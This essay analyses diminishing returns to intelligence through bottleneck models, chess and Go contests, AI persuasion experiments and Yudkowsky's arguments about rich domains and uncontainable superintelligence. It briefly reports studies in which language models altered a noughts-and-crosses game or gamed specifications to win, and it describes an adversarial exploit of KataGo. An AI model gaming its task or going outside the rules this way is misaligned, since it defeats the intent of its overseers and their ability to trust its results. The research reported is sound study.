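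Amodei says the mRNA vaccines took nine months, which for Moderna's is the time from the first injection to emergency authorisation, and that about two months would arguably have been enough. Two months wasn't possible under the rules of the time, because the two doses were four weeks apart and the American regulator wanted at least half the volunteers followed for two months after the second. A regulator could accept less follow-up, or let researchers infect volunteers deliberately. Much of this delay therefore came from human choices that a persuasive case might change, though side effects that take two months to appear would still take that long.

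Amodei argues more convincingly that most trials are slow because most drugs barely work. By the formula for drug trials above, a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many patients. Intelligence can therefore shorten trials by finding better drugs.

### Intelligence saturation

Amdahl's law is about time. Economists use a more general formula for how two inputs combine into output. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, applied it to intelligence I and physical input P, which covers bodies, machines and anything else that acts on the world:

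Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is output, τ is the weight on physical input, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, like a cook and a kitchen. If ρ is between 0 and 1, they are substitutes, like a cook and a supplier of ready meals. When the weights are equal and ρ is −1, the formula becomes

Y = 2IP / (I + P)

The table shows output for three values of ρ as intelligence grows and physical input stays at 1.

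| Intelligence | Output, ρ = −1 | Output, ρ = −0.67 | Output, ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.11 | 3.72 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 2.64 | 18.8 |
| No limit | 2 | 2.83 | No limit |

When ρ is −1, the first tenfold increase in intelligence adds 0.82 to output, the next adds 0.16, and output never passes 2. When ρ is 0.25, output grows without limit as intelligence increases.

Kording and Marinescu conclude that if physical input stays fixed and ρ is negative, the gain from more AI falls towards zero however fast AI improves, and wages level off too. They call this "intelligence saturation". They point out that building a car takes steel, rubber and energy as well as intelligence.

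The conclusion follows from the sign of ρ, but nobody has measured ρ for intelligence and physical input. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge this and take their value of −0.67 from estimates of how easily labour and capital replace each other in American factories. Even if that value is right, the ceiling on output could be high. With their baseline weight of 0.2 on physical input, unlimited intelligence would multiply output by about 11 if both inputs started at 1. This isn't a forecast, because they chose the weight to illustrate a pattern in wages.

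The historical evidence is suggestive at best. Computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point a year to economic growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s, while computing power doubled every two years or so. This fits saturation, but it also fits firms being slow to reorganise. In other studies, ever more researchers produce ever smaller advances. Those studies combine the effect of adding researchers with the effect of problems getting harder, and neither is the same as making each researcher more intelligent. The psychologist Lewis Terman's study of gifted children rejected two future Nobel prize winners because their IQs were too low, though this may reflect the limits of IQ tests more than the limits of intelligence.

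### Bottlenecks in research

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats a research project as a large set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. In his model, AI's effect on progress depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how badly a slow task holds up the others. His main example sets the strength of these bottlenecks to the equivalent of ρ = −1.

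Suppose a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and the rest on people. If its machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. If AI improved only half of the machine tasks, because the others need equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

Amdahl's law would give 1.5 in the first case, the inverse of two thirds. The other factor of 1.5 arises because the machine tasks now cost nothing, so the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the human tasks, 1.5 times as much as before. Multiplying the two factors gives 2.25. The second gain disappears when money can't speed up the remaining tasks; for example, hiring more nurses would not have shortened the four weeks between vaccine doses.

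Much larger gains become possible if AI takes over tasks that people now do.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

These figures are upper limits because they assume that AI is infinitely good at every task it does. If AI can do less than about half of the human tasks, no amount of intelligence produces a tenfold speed-up, which is Jones's threshold for "transformative" AI. He concludes that how many tasks AI can do matters much more than how well it does a few. Pure mathematics and software might therefore speed up enormously, and drug development only modestly. He adds that health and the economy depend on many kinds of research at once, so the slowest fields would further limit the overall gains.

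Jones bases his estimate of how strong the bottlenecks are on a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, whose median estimate was about −1. That study looked at how the abilities of team members combine, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. He also observes that his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in economics hasn't sped up nearly as much.

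Jones and Amodei agree that scarce inputs limit the returns to intelligence. They disagree mostly about how much of research AI would be unable to do. Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that plans experiments, invents methods, and runs laboratory robots or tells people what to do. But if it tells a technician to feed the mice, a person is still doing that task. If such work makes up a large share of the tasks and robots can't do it, Amodei's tenfold speed-up is impossible in Jones's model. Amodei would reply that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology, so choosing better experiments matters far more than doing the same ones faster.

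### Writing code and releasing software

Software is a useful test because programmers leave a record of each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier.

Developers who used every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, wrote or changed about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Lines of code exaggerate the drop in gains from code to releases, because an AI can easily write a long program where a short one would do.

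Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work needed at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, equivalent to ρ = −3. At that value, if a stage depends equally on incoming code and human effort, an infinite supply of code would raise the stage's output by only 26%.

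The gap between 180% and 30% is slightly misleading because the 180% includes commits by autonomous agents. Those agents can't publish releases, so Demirer and colleagues didn't estimate their effect on releases. Agents that work alongside a developer give a fairer comparison, and with these alone commits rose by 109% and releases by 20%. Each release might also contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases would miss. In four app marketplaces, though, the number of new apps grew while total use of new apps did not.

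Not every study finds such a large rise in coding. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimated that AI writes 29% of Americans' Python functions, and that this raised their output of code by 3.6%. The 3.6% estimate covers developers in general, including those who hardly use AI.

None of the bottlenecks in software is physical. A better AI might be able to review code, for example, but no AI can make a mouse age faster. The gain in commits from one tool, Claude Code, rose sharply when a stronger model came out in late 2025. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers expect AI to ease the later bottlenecks as it improves. The study is therefore good evidence that speeding up one stage of a process has limited value, but weak evidence that the limit is permanent.

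### Replacing experiments and adding capacity

Intelligence can replace some physical work, for example by helping researchers design better experiments. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. Testing them one at a time could take 999 tests, but a cleverer researcher needs only ten. The researcher numbers the samples from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits, and mixes one pool for each digit from the samples that have a 1 in that position. A positive test means the contaminated sample's number has a 1 there, and a negative test means it has a 0, so the ten results give its number.

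Here intelligence has replaced 989 tests, and the other ten can run at the same time. But nine yes-or-no tests can produce only 512 patterns of results, too few to tell 1,000 samples apart, so no design could use fewer than ten. Better design can replace experiments only until researchers reach the minimum number they need, after which thought and experiments are complements again. The method also requires a test sensitive enough to detect one bad sample among 500.

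Simulation can replace an experiment when people know the relevant laws well and have enough computing power. Engineers test most of a new chip's circuits on a computer before making the chip, because they know how transistors behave. Nobody can do this for a new drug in a human body. Amodei suggests that AI might develop cell and animal models, or even simulations, that predict more accurately what will happen in people. But researchers would have to check such a model against real patients before a regulator could trust it, and again before using it for a new kind of drug.

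When simulation replaces only part of a process, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup. If laboratory screening takes two years and trials take five, a perfect, instant simulation of the screening makes the whole process 1.4 times as fast. The speedup can be larger if the simulation also finds drugs that work better, since their trials are shorter.

Researchers can avoid a long wait by measuring something that changes sooner. It might take decades to show that a drug slows ageing, and Amodei notes that we could double the human lifespan without knowing for some time that we had. He thinks the most important need here may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, which would show within months whether a drug was working. The marker can replace the long trial only if it still tracks lifespan in people who take the drug, and confirming that takes at least one long study.

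The last option is to use intelligence to build more physical capacity, such as laboratories, robots or a larger particle accelerator. Intelligence and physical input are still complements, but physical input is no longer fixed, so the ceiling on output rises. In the formula 2IP/(I + P), doubling P raises the ceiling from 2 to 4. If P equaled the square root of I, output would go from 1 to 4.8 to 18.2 as intelligence went from 1 to 10 to 100, with no upper limit.

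Physical capacity has so far been slow to respond. Kording and Marinescu report that the average price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving roughly every 13 years, while the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. They accept that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into ones computers can do, which would make the two inputs easier to substitute for each other. AI that could design and run factories might speed this up, but new factories would still take time to build. An agent with only a month to finish, however intelligent, would have to work with roughly the existing equipment, while one with thirty years could use its intelligence to build more.

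## Contests with other agents and problems posed by nature

There is some reason to expect the returns to intelligence to stay high in contests with other agents, even where the returns to studying something like concrete have levelled off. In a problem posed by nature, an agent's chance of success depends on its own ability, and the problem doesn't change as the agent improves. Concrete hardens the same way however well engineers understand it. In a contest, the chance of success depends on the gap between the agent's ability and its opponents' ability, and the opponents can improve too. A rival company, for example, changes its plans when its competitors improve.

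### Leads and deficits

The Elo formula makes this precise. For a player with a lead of d rating points, it amounts to

odds of success = 10^(d/400)

In the Elo system, every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of 400 gives odds of 10 to 1 and a lead of 800 gives 100 to 1. The rating gap is proportional to the log-odds, with about 174 points per unit of natural log-odds. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) uses an equivalent form, in which a player's rating is proportional to the logarithm of their "playing strength" and the odds are the ratio of the two players' strengths.

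| Lead over the opponent | Expected score | Gain from 100 more points |
|---|---|---|
| −800 | 0.01 | 0.8 percentage points |
| −400 | 0.09 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 14.0 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 3.8 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.4 |

A player who is 800 Elo points ahead gains almost nothing from further improvement. If the opponent improves by 400 points, the leader's expected score falls to 91%, and another 100 points would raise it nearly nine times as much as before. If two equal players improve at the same rate forever, each keeps an expected score of 50%. Neither ends up winning more often, but extra ability always helps, since either player could add 14 percentage points by getting 100 points ahead.

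### Computing power in chess and Hex

Chess provides the longest record of how extra computing power affects performance in a contest. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) followed chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points, or about 73 per doubling. The team that built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had assumed 200 points per tenfold increase. Programmers also found better methods over those decades, which probably account for some of the 242 points.

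A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses chess ratings as an example of sharply diminishing returns to computing power. Returns per operation do diminish, since ratings rose by steady amounts while computing power multiplied. But in a contest, the ratio between the two sides' computing power matters. At 73 rating points per doubling, a program with twice its opponent's computing power scores 60% of the points, whether the two examine thousands of positions or billions.

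The gain per doubling isn't constant, though. In figures Blass posted in *stockfish increasing returns with low nodes*, the leading engine Stockfish gained only 40 rating points when it went from 100 positions per move to 200, but 286 when it went from 3,125 to 6,250, and another 286 at the next doubling. At normal speeds the gains shrink. In rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, another engine, Komodo Dragon, gained 55 points when its time per move doubled from one second to two, then 47, 44 and 34 from the next three doublings. Stockfish's gains in the same test were less regular (37, 35, 15 and 27). *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a newer engine that plays at a rating of 1,658 with no search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, but the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. A smaller copy of the engine, several hundred points weaker, gained 176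 from the same step.

Draws explain much of the shrinkage. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides in chess leads to a draw, and top engines now draw each other so often that Stockfish's testers start games from deliberately unbalanced openings. If 90% of games are drawn, an engine that wins all the others scores 55%, which the formula converts to a lead of 35 points. If 98% are drawn, the largest possible lead is 7 points. In the forum thread *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (March 2026), Blass claimed that top engines now gain almost nothing from doubling their speed, where they once gained about 70 points. Another member was sceptical, since doubling the speed is the same as doubling the thinking time. Both could be right, because an engine can find better moves and still draw.

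In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a board of hexagons, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. There are no ties. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained about 200 programs on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and played them against each other. In the range where performance was improving, ten times the training computation added 500 rating points, so a program with twice its opponent's computation won roughly two thirds of the games. Jones points out that a very simple game would give the same odds, one in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation and the highest number wins. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) also found that ratings rise with the logarithm of computation in Connect Four and Pentago.

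On every board, the programs' ratings stopped rising once the programs reached perfect play. Each extra row multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 4×4 board offers far less room for skill than a 9×9 one. Once two players both play a game perfectly, neither gains from further improvement, even though they are competing.

### Playing without a queen

A strong engine beats every human from the normal starting position, so more skill can't improve that result. Giving the human extra material makes the contest close again. In 2020 the engine Komodo, already far stronger than any human, played without a knight against the grandmaster David Smerdon and lost five games out of six. Developers of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, then trained a version for such handicaps. In 2024 that version played 18 quick games without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr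 Lenderman, winning 14 and losing 2, according to Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024).

At a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025, Leela Chess Zero played many games at once, at blitz speed, against strong club players and masters. Each opponent had 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move, and was competing for prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela started without a rook in 31 games against opponents with an average rating of 2166, and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. All five winners played with at least 97% accuracy, as judged by Stockfish.

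In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore its engine, Leela, over 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won by 20 to 14.

These matches show a high return to skill, but also a limit that depends on the opponent. A player who makes no mistakes always wins with an extra queen, so Leela can succeed only when its opponents make mistakes, and they make fewer when they have more time to think. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of about 2900 in blitz against some of the world's top 50 players, but at about 2300 in the long games in Jerusalem. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs these programs at home, estimates that in long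 games a player rated 2400 would score evenly against Leela with an extra rook, and one rated 2600 with an extra knight. The best players are rated above 2800, so by his estimate they should beat Leela in long games if it starts without a knight.

### How luck dilutes skill

In poker, a better player can lose for hours. Suppose a strong player wins an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets), with a standard deviation of 100 big blinds per 100 hands. The table shows the chance that this player is ahead, and the chance for a player who averages 10 big blinds per 100 hands.

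| Hands played | Edge of 5 | Edge of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 94% | 99.9% |

Doubling the edge raises the chance of finishing ahead by 2 percentage points over 100 hands, 15 over 10,000, and 6 over 100,000. Luck mostly outweighs the extra skill in a short session, and in a very long one the smaller edge was already nearly enough. The program Libratus beat four top professionals in 2017, but it took 120,000 hands to make the result convincing. The organisers also dealt each set of cards twice, with the sides reversed, so that lucky cards would cancel out.

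An agent can overcome luck by playing many times for small stakes, as an insurer or a trading firm does. A general who has to win a single battle can't do this, so luck puts an upper limit on the general's probability of winning, and that limit stays the same however intelligent either side becomes.

### Go programs with a hidden weakness

Elo ratings assume that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) shows how badly this assumption can fail. The researchers trained an adversary program specifically to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surround and capture the ring, which worked because KataGo misjudged the danger to stones in that shape. The trick still worked when KataGo searched up to ten million positions per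 move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned to do it without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

KataGo's developer responded by training the program on games of this kind. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found that this helped but did not solve the problem. A new adversary won 65% of its games against a December 2023 version of KataGo, and another won 56% against a further-trained May 2024 version that searched more than 65,000 positions per move. The later attacks succeeded less often than the original, but they used positions that a human would handle easily.

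KataGo's losses to a weaker program are an exception to the idea that a large lead in ability makes winning almost certain. A weaker player with detailed knowledge of a stronger one can win by exploiting a single error. But researchers found KataGo's weakness by training a program against it repeatedly, which itself took cognitive ability, and few opponents would let themselves be studied like that. KataGo also learned only Go, and a more general mind might notice the pattern after losing one ring of stones. Judging by the defences available in 2024, programs like KataGo don't seem to learn the general lesson so easily.

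### Persuading people

Persuasion matters here because an agent that can persuade people can win contests with little power of its own. Several large experiments by overlapping teams measured persuasion as the increase in people's agreement with a political position, in percentage points on a 0-to-100 scale, compared with people whom nobody tried to persuade.

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested messages of 150 to 250 words on 25,982 American adults. Human researchers wrote some of the messages, and 24 language models of very different sizes wrote the rest. A model of average size moved its readers by 5.8 points. The best-fitting curve implied that a model ten times larger than the biggest in the study (taken to have 300 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model) would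 move them less than one point further. The larger models seemed to do better mainly because they wrote coherently and kept to the topic, which the best ones already did every time. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the persuasiveness of single messages may soon reach an "effective ceiling". In an earlier version, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), they estimated a ceiling of about 12 points, but cautioned that it could be higher for models trained to persuade, because they had not trained any of theirs to do so.

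In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which later appeared in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a message it had written. Ten times the training computation added about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their training after the main stage were 3.5 points apart, more than the researchers predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation. They also trained a model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would shift a person's opinion most, and using its choices raised a small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9. Information about the person, such as age and politics, added less than half a point. With all the best settings together, the researchers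 estimated an effect of 15.9 points.

Neither study compared AI with the best human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did, in 18,978 conversations. Its human persuaders included laypeople from an online survey pool, "selected" laypeople who were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

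| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 9.7 |
| AI | about 12.9 |

No individual human reliably beat the AI. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Conversations with the AI raised donations by 21 pence, and conversations with canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

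The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When slowed down, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its conversations contained about 12 fact-checkable claims instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuasion rose with the logarithm of the number of such claims, so tripling them added about four points. A reader can also take in only a limited number of claims in 15 minutes.

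The results suggest a ceiling on what larger models gain from single messages, but they don't establish one for persuasion in general. Each study that changed the method found a larger effect than the one before, although the experiments used different people and issues. The slowed AI and the coached debaters may have tied because both were near the limit for that many words, or because neither was especially good. Nobody has yet tested a system far more capable than the models of early 2026.

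A stronger limit may be that the effects fade. Among the same people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid to have a conversation. A campaign has to find people willing to talk, and how many it reaches may matter more than how well it argues.

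These experiments also exposed each person to only one side. In an election, both parties can use the same AI. Either would lose ground by not using it, but if both use it, the effects might largely cancel. If there is a firm limit on persuasion, a party can't get far ahead of an opponent already close to that limit, just as a chess engine can't get far ahead of an opponent that nearly always draws.

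### Discoveries that last

Scientific research is the main example of a problem posed by nature, and its returns seem to be falling. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared the number of researchers in various industries with the growth their work produced. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity across the American economy halves every 13 years, according to a summary quoted by Warsh in *The great productivity stagnation*. Steady growth would therefore require research effort to rise by about 5.5% a year, and Bloom and colleagues find that rising effort has made up for falling productivity.

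The decline in research productivity depends partly on the choice of scale. Bloom and colleagues count a doubling as one unit of progress, however many transistors it adds. After twenty doublings, the next one adds about a million times as many transistors per chip as the first did, which far exceeds the 18-fold increase in researchers. *Should-Read*, a comment from Equitable Growth, a Washington economics research centre, questions the use of proportional growth as the benchmark. A reasonable answer is that people care more about proportional gains as they get richer, but the comment is right that falling productivity in this sense doesn't mean that each researcher adds less in absolute terms.

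A more important reply is that discoveries are usually permanent. If there are 100 diseases and researchers cure a tenth of the remaining ones each year, they cure 10 in the first year, 9 in the second and 8.1 in the third. Returns diminish every year, but after ten years researchers have cured 65 diseases, and nobody has to discover those cures again. By contrast, if two equally strong chess engines each gain 50 rating points a year for ten years, each still scores 50% against the other at the end, although either developer would have fallen behind by stopping.

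This reply shows that diminishing returns to research can coexist with enormous total gains, though not that the next discovery will be easier. It also shows that once a problem has a lasting solution, more intelligence is no longer useful for solving it. For example, engineers who know how to make concrete that lasts a century don't need greater intelligence to reinvent it each year.

Some natural problems change in response to what people do. Penicillin killed most staphylococcus bacteria when doctors began using it in the 1940s, but the few resistant bacteria survived and multiplied, and within about a decade many hospital infections no longer responded to it. Evolution can therefore restore the returns to medical research, much as a rival's response would, though evolution does not plan ahead.

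### How far rivals keep the return high

As the table of leads and deficits shows, extra ability helps most against a near equal and very little when an agent is far ahead or far behind, so rivals keep the return high only if they stay close. Human chess players are not improving nearly fast enough to threaten Stockfish, so more skill would add almost nothing to its results in a normal game against a human. An AI far more capable than any human would likewise gain almost nothing from more ability in an ordinary contest with people, unless other AIs were close behind or the people began with a large advantage.

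Extra intelligence can also make almost no difference when resources are very unequal. Under the rule for Hex, a program with a hundredth of its opponent's computation wins about 0.3% of its games, and doubling its computation raises that to about 0.7%. In war, numbers may matter even more than quality. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out that when every soldier can fire at any enemy, an army's strength is proportional to its soldiers' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number. An army outnumbered three to one then needs soldiers nine times as effective to break even. Lanchester's model overstates how much numbers matter because it leaves out ambushes, alliances and other ways a clever commander could avoid such a battle. In Leela's games without a queen, better planning likewise overcame a deficit that would once have made any strong player resign.

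The claim that contests keep returns to intelligence high is therefore most convincing for near-equal rivals who meet many times in a game that neither has mastered, such as trading firms or attackers and defenders in computer security. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks resemble chess, which counts against extending the claim much further. The claim also applies only to agents with opponents, which someone buying a pint of milk usually doesn't have.

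## Rich domains and strategies we cannot foresee

A person with no opponents can still gain from more intelligence if there are better ways to reach their goal than anyone has found. Many people who expect returns to stay high think such ways usually exist. Yudkowsky makes this expectation more precise with his idea of a rich domain. A domain is the set of situations and actions an agent deals with, such as a board game or a market.

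Yudkowsky calls a domain rich, relative to human intelligence, if it meets two conditions. First, its possible strategies are too many and too irregular for us to find all the best ones. Second, its known rules don't let us easily prove that some event can't happen or some goal can't be reached. Chess meets the first condition but only partly meets the second. Nobody can examine every possible game, but we can easily prove that a player with only a king left can't win.

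He orders domains from logical noughts and crosses through logical chess, logical Go, real-world noughts and crosses, the human brain and the Internet to the real world as a whole. A "logical" game consists only of its rules. Real-world noughts and crosses comes after logical Go because two people with a pencil and paper can do many things that the rules don't mention.

Yudkowsky lists ways a real chess player could try to win. The player could choose a move likely to fool this particular opponent, annoy them, bribe them with sweets or with wins in later games, drug them, shoot them, or switch the pieces when they aren't looking. The player could also bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent appears to have cheated. Or they could get what the victory would bring, such as the prize money, in some other way. Most of these options don't help someone who wants to win fairly,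 so how rich a domain is depends partly on what the agent wants.

Some AI systems already go outside the rules of a game to win. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) found that language models told to win at noughts and crosses sometimes altered the game instead of playing it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found that every model tested reached high scores by unintended means in most of eight settings. But the researchers had built these openings into their tests, so the results don't show that the models can find strategies people couldn't foresee.

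### Being unforeseeable without being smarter

An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain when we can't hold all of its possible strategies in our minds or predict sharply what it can and can't do. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of a strong chess program playing a novice. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, but the program is easy to contain cognitively in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't reach out and knock over the board.

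Vingean unpredictability is the special case in which an agent is uncontainable because it is smarter than us. If you could always predict Deep Blue's next move, you could play chess as well as Deep Blue by making that move yourself. It is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. According to Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a website about AI safety and mathematics, Vinge once tried to write a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that nobody could write that story.

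Arbital also describes an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. In every position, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. You are as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

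An agent therefore doesn't have to be smarter than us to find strategies we cannot foresee. Yudkowsky explains that a less competent agent may search a part of the domain that people find hard to search. For example, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002 how they used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a design and keeps the versions that score best, to produce an oscillator, a circuit with a regularly repeating signal. One resulting circuit was in effect a radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers. Few engineers would have expected that, but the algorithm contained no knowledge of electronics, and the circuit would have been useless away from those computers.

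Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable when it knows facts that we don't and we wouldn't recognise its strategy as a good one even if we saw it. People in the eleventh century could have understood a plan to cool a house by running river water over its surfaces, but they wouldn't have understood a sketch of an air conditioner, because they didn't know that a compressed gas cools when it expands.

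We can sometimes predict the result without predicting the actions. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of Stockfish, which we can predict will beat us even though we can't predict its moves. It adds that the smarter an AI is, the easier it becomes to predict that it will reach its goal. This is true only of goals that the AI can reach. We are confident about Stockfish because it has beaten people at chess so often that we know it can win. Nobody has a similar record for reversing ageing. Arbital accepts that the expectation can fail in very simple, closed domains, and it does fail at noughts and crosses. It can also fail in complicated domains if something other than intelligence puts the goal out of reach.

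### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned Vinge's idea into a formal claim. In *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), he says that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its goals, even if we know what those goals are. He proves it by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
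2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof rules out only someone who could predict every decision in every situation. You can predict that a superintelligent shopper will use the shop next door without becoming superintelligent yourself. So the proof shows at most that we would get some decision wrong, not how many we would get wrong or whether they matter. A person could also predict a system's decisions without being clever, by running a second copy of it on the same inputs. Yampolskiy himself accepts that we can do better than chance and can usually predict a system's overall behaviour.

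He also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will behave in some particular way. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), answers a similar use of the theorem. Engineers study particular programs, and they routinely predict some of what those programs will do. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but we can prove Pythagoras' theorem.

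Yampolskiy's proof doesn't show how steeply success rises with ability. In a level chess position, ten moves might all lead to a draw, and a player who chooses among them unpredictably will win no more often than one who chooses predictably. He suggests estimating how surprising an agent is from the gap in intelligence between it and its predictor, but RandomBlue's moves are as surprising as Deep Blue's and much worse. He also suggests that all instrumental goals may reduce to a single drive to become the most intelligent agent possible. That would require the returns to intelligence to stay high for every goal, which doesn't follow from our inability to foresee an agent's moves.

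### The argument for persistently high returns

Rich domains suggest a better argument for high returns:

1. Almost all real goals belong to rich domains.
2. In a rich domain, some of the best strategies are beyond our ability to find, but a more intelligent agent could find them.
3. A limit that we have proved only for the strategies we know therefore doesn't apply to a more intelligent agent.
4. So we should expect returns to intelligence to stay high well beyond the human level.

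Yudkowsky bases the first premise on the idea that most real things are connected to many other real things. His version covers domains that are rich and domains that might be, as far as we know. Because "almost all" and "might be" are vague, he also gives a working version of the claim. If a superintelligence can do more than report whether a mathematical statement follows from the standard axioms, he says we should assume at least a one-in-three chance that we can't cognitively contain it.

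He meant this as advice for people working on AI safety, who he thinks should expect a smarter agent to exploit the smallest gap in their reasoning. The advice is sensible, but a cautious assumption is weaker than a forecast. An engineer may design a bridge to survive a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year without predicting that it will happen. A one-in-three chance of unforeseen strategies is more than enough reason to take precautions, but it does not establish whether a more intelligent agent would achieve its goals more often.

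A goal in a rich domain can also leave almost no room for improvement. The walk to the shop takes place in the real world, the richest domain on the spectrum, but someone who already comes home with the milk 98 times out of 100 can raise their chance of success by at most two percentage points.

The second premise is harder to assess. Let p(K) be the highest chance of success with the strategies people know, and p(A) the highest chance with every possible strategy. Since the known strategies are among the possible ones,

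p(A) ≥ p(K)

A domain can count as rich merely because nobody has proved a limit, and failing to prove that something is impossible is not evidence that it is possible. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and until 2007 nobody could prove how a perfectly played game would end. Then Jonathan Schaeffer's team, which had begun the computation in 1989, showed that it would be a draw. Marion Tinsley, probably the best human player ever, had lost fewer than ten games in a career of about 45 years. Despite the vast number of positions, there was no strategy that would have beaten him regularly. Go also had far too many positions to search, but there machines did find ways to beat every human. Nobody could have known from the number of positions alone which game had room for improvement.

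History provides better evidence for the second premise. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that people in the tenth century could not have contained those in the twentieth, although both were the same species, so we are unlikely to be the first generation to know all the true laws of nature. This is a good reason to think that undiscovered strategies exist, but a weaker reason to think that intelligence would be enough to find them, because people in the twentieth century weren't born much cleverer. They had inherited centuries of experiments and tools. Without these, a genius in the eleventh century who thought of the air conditioner could not have built its compressor.

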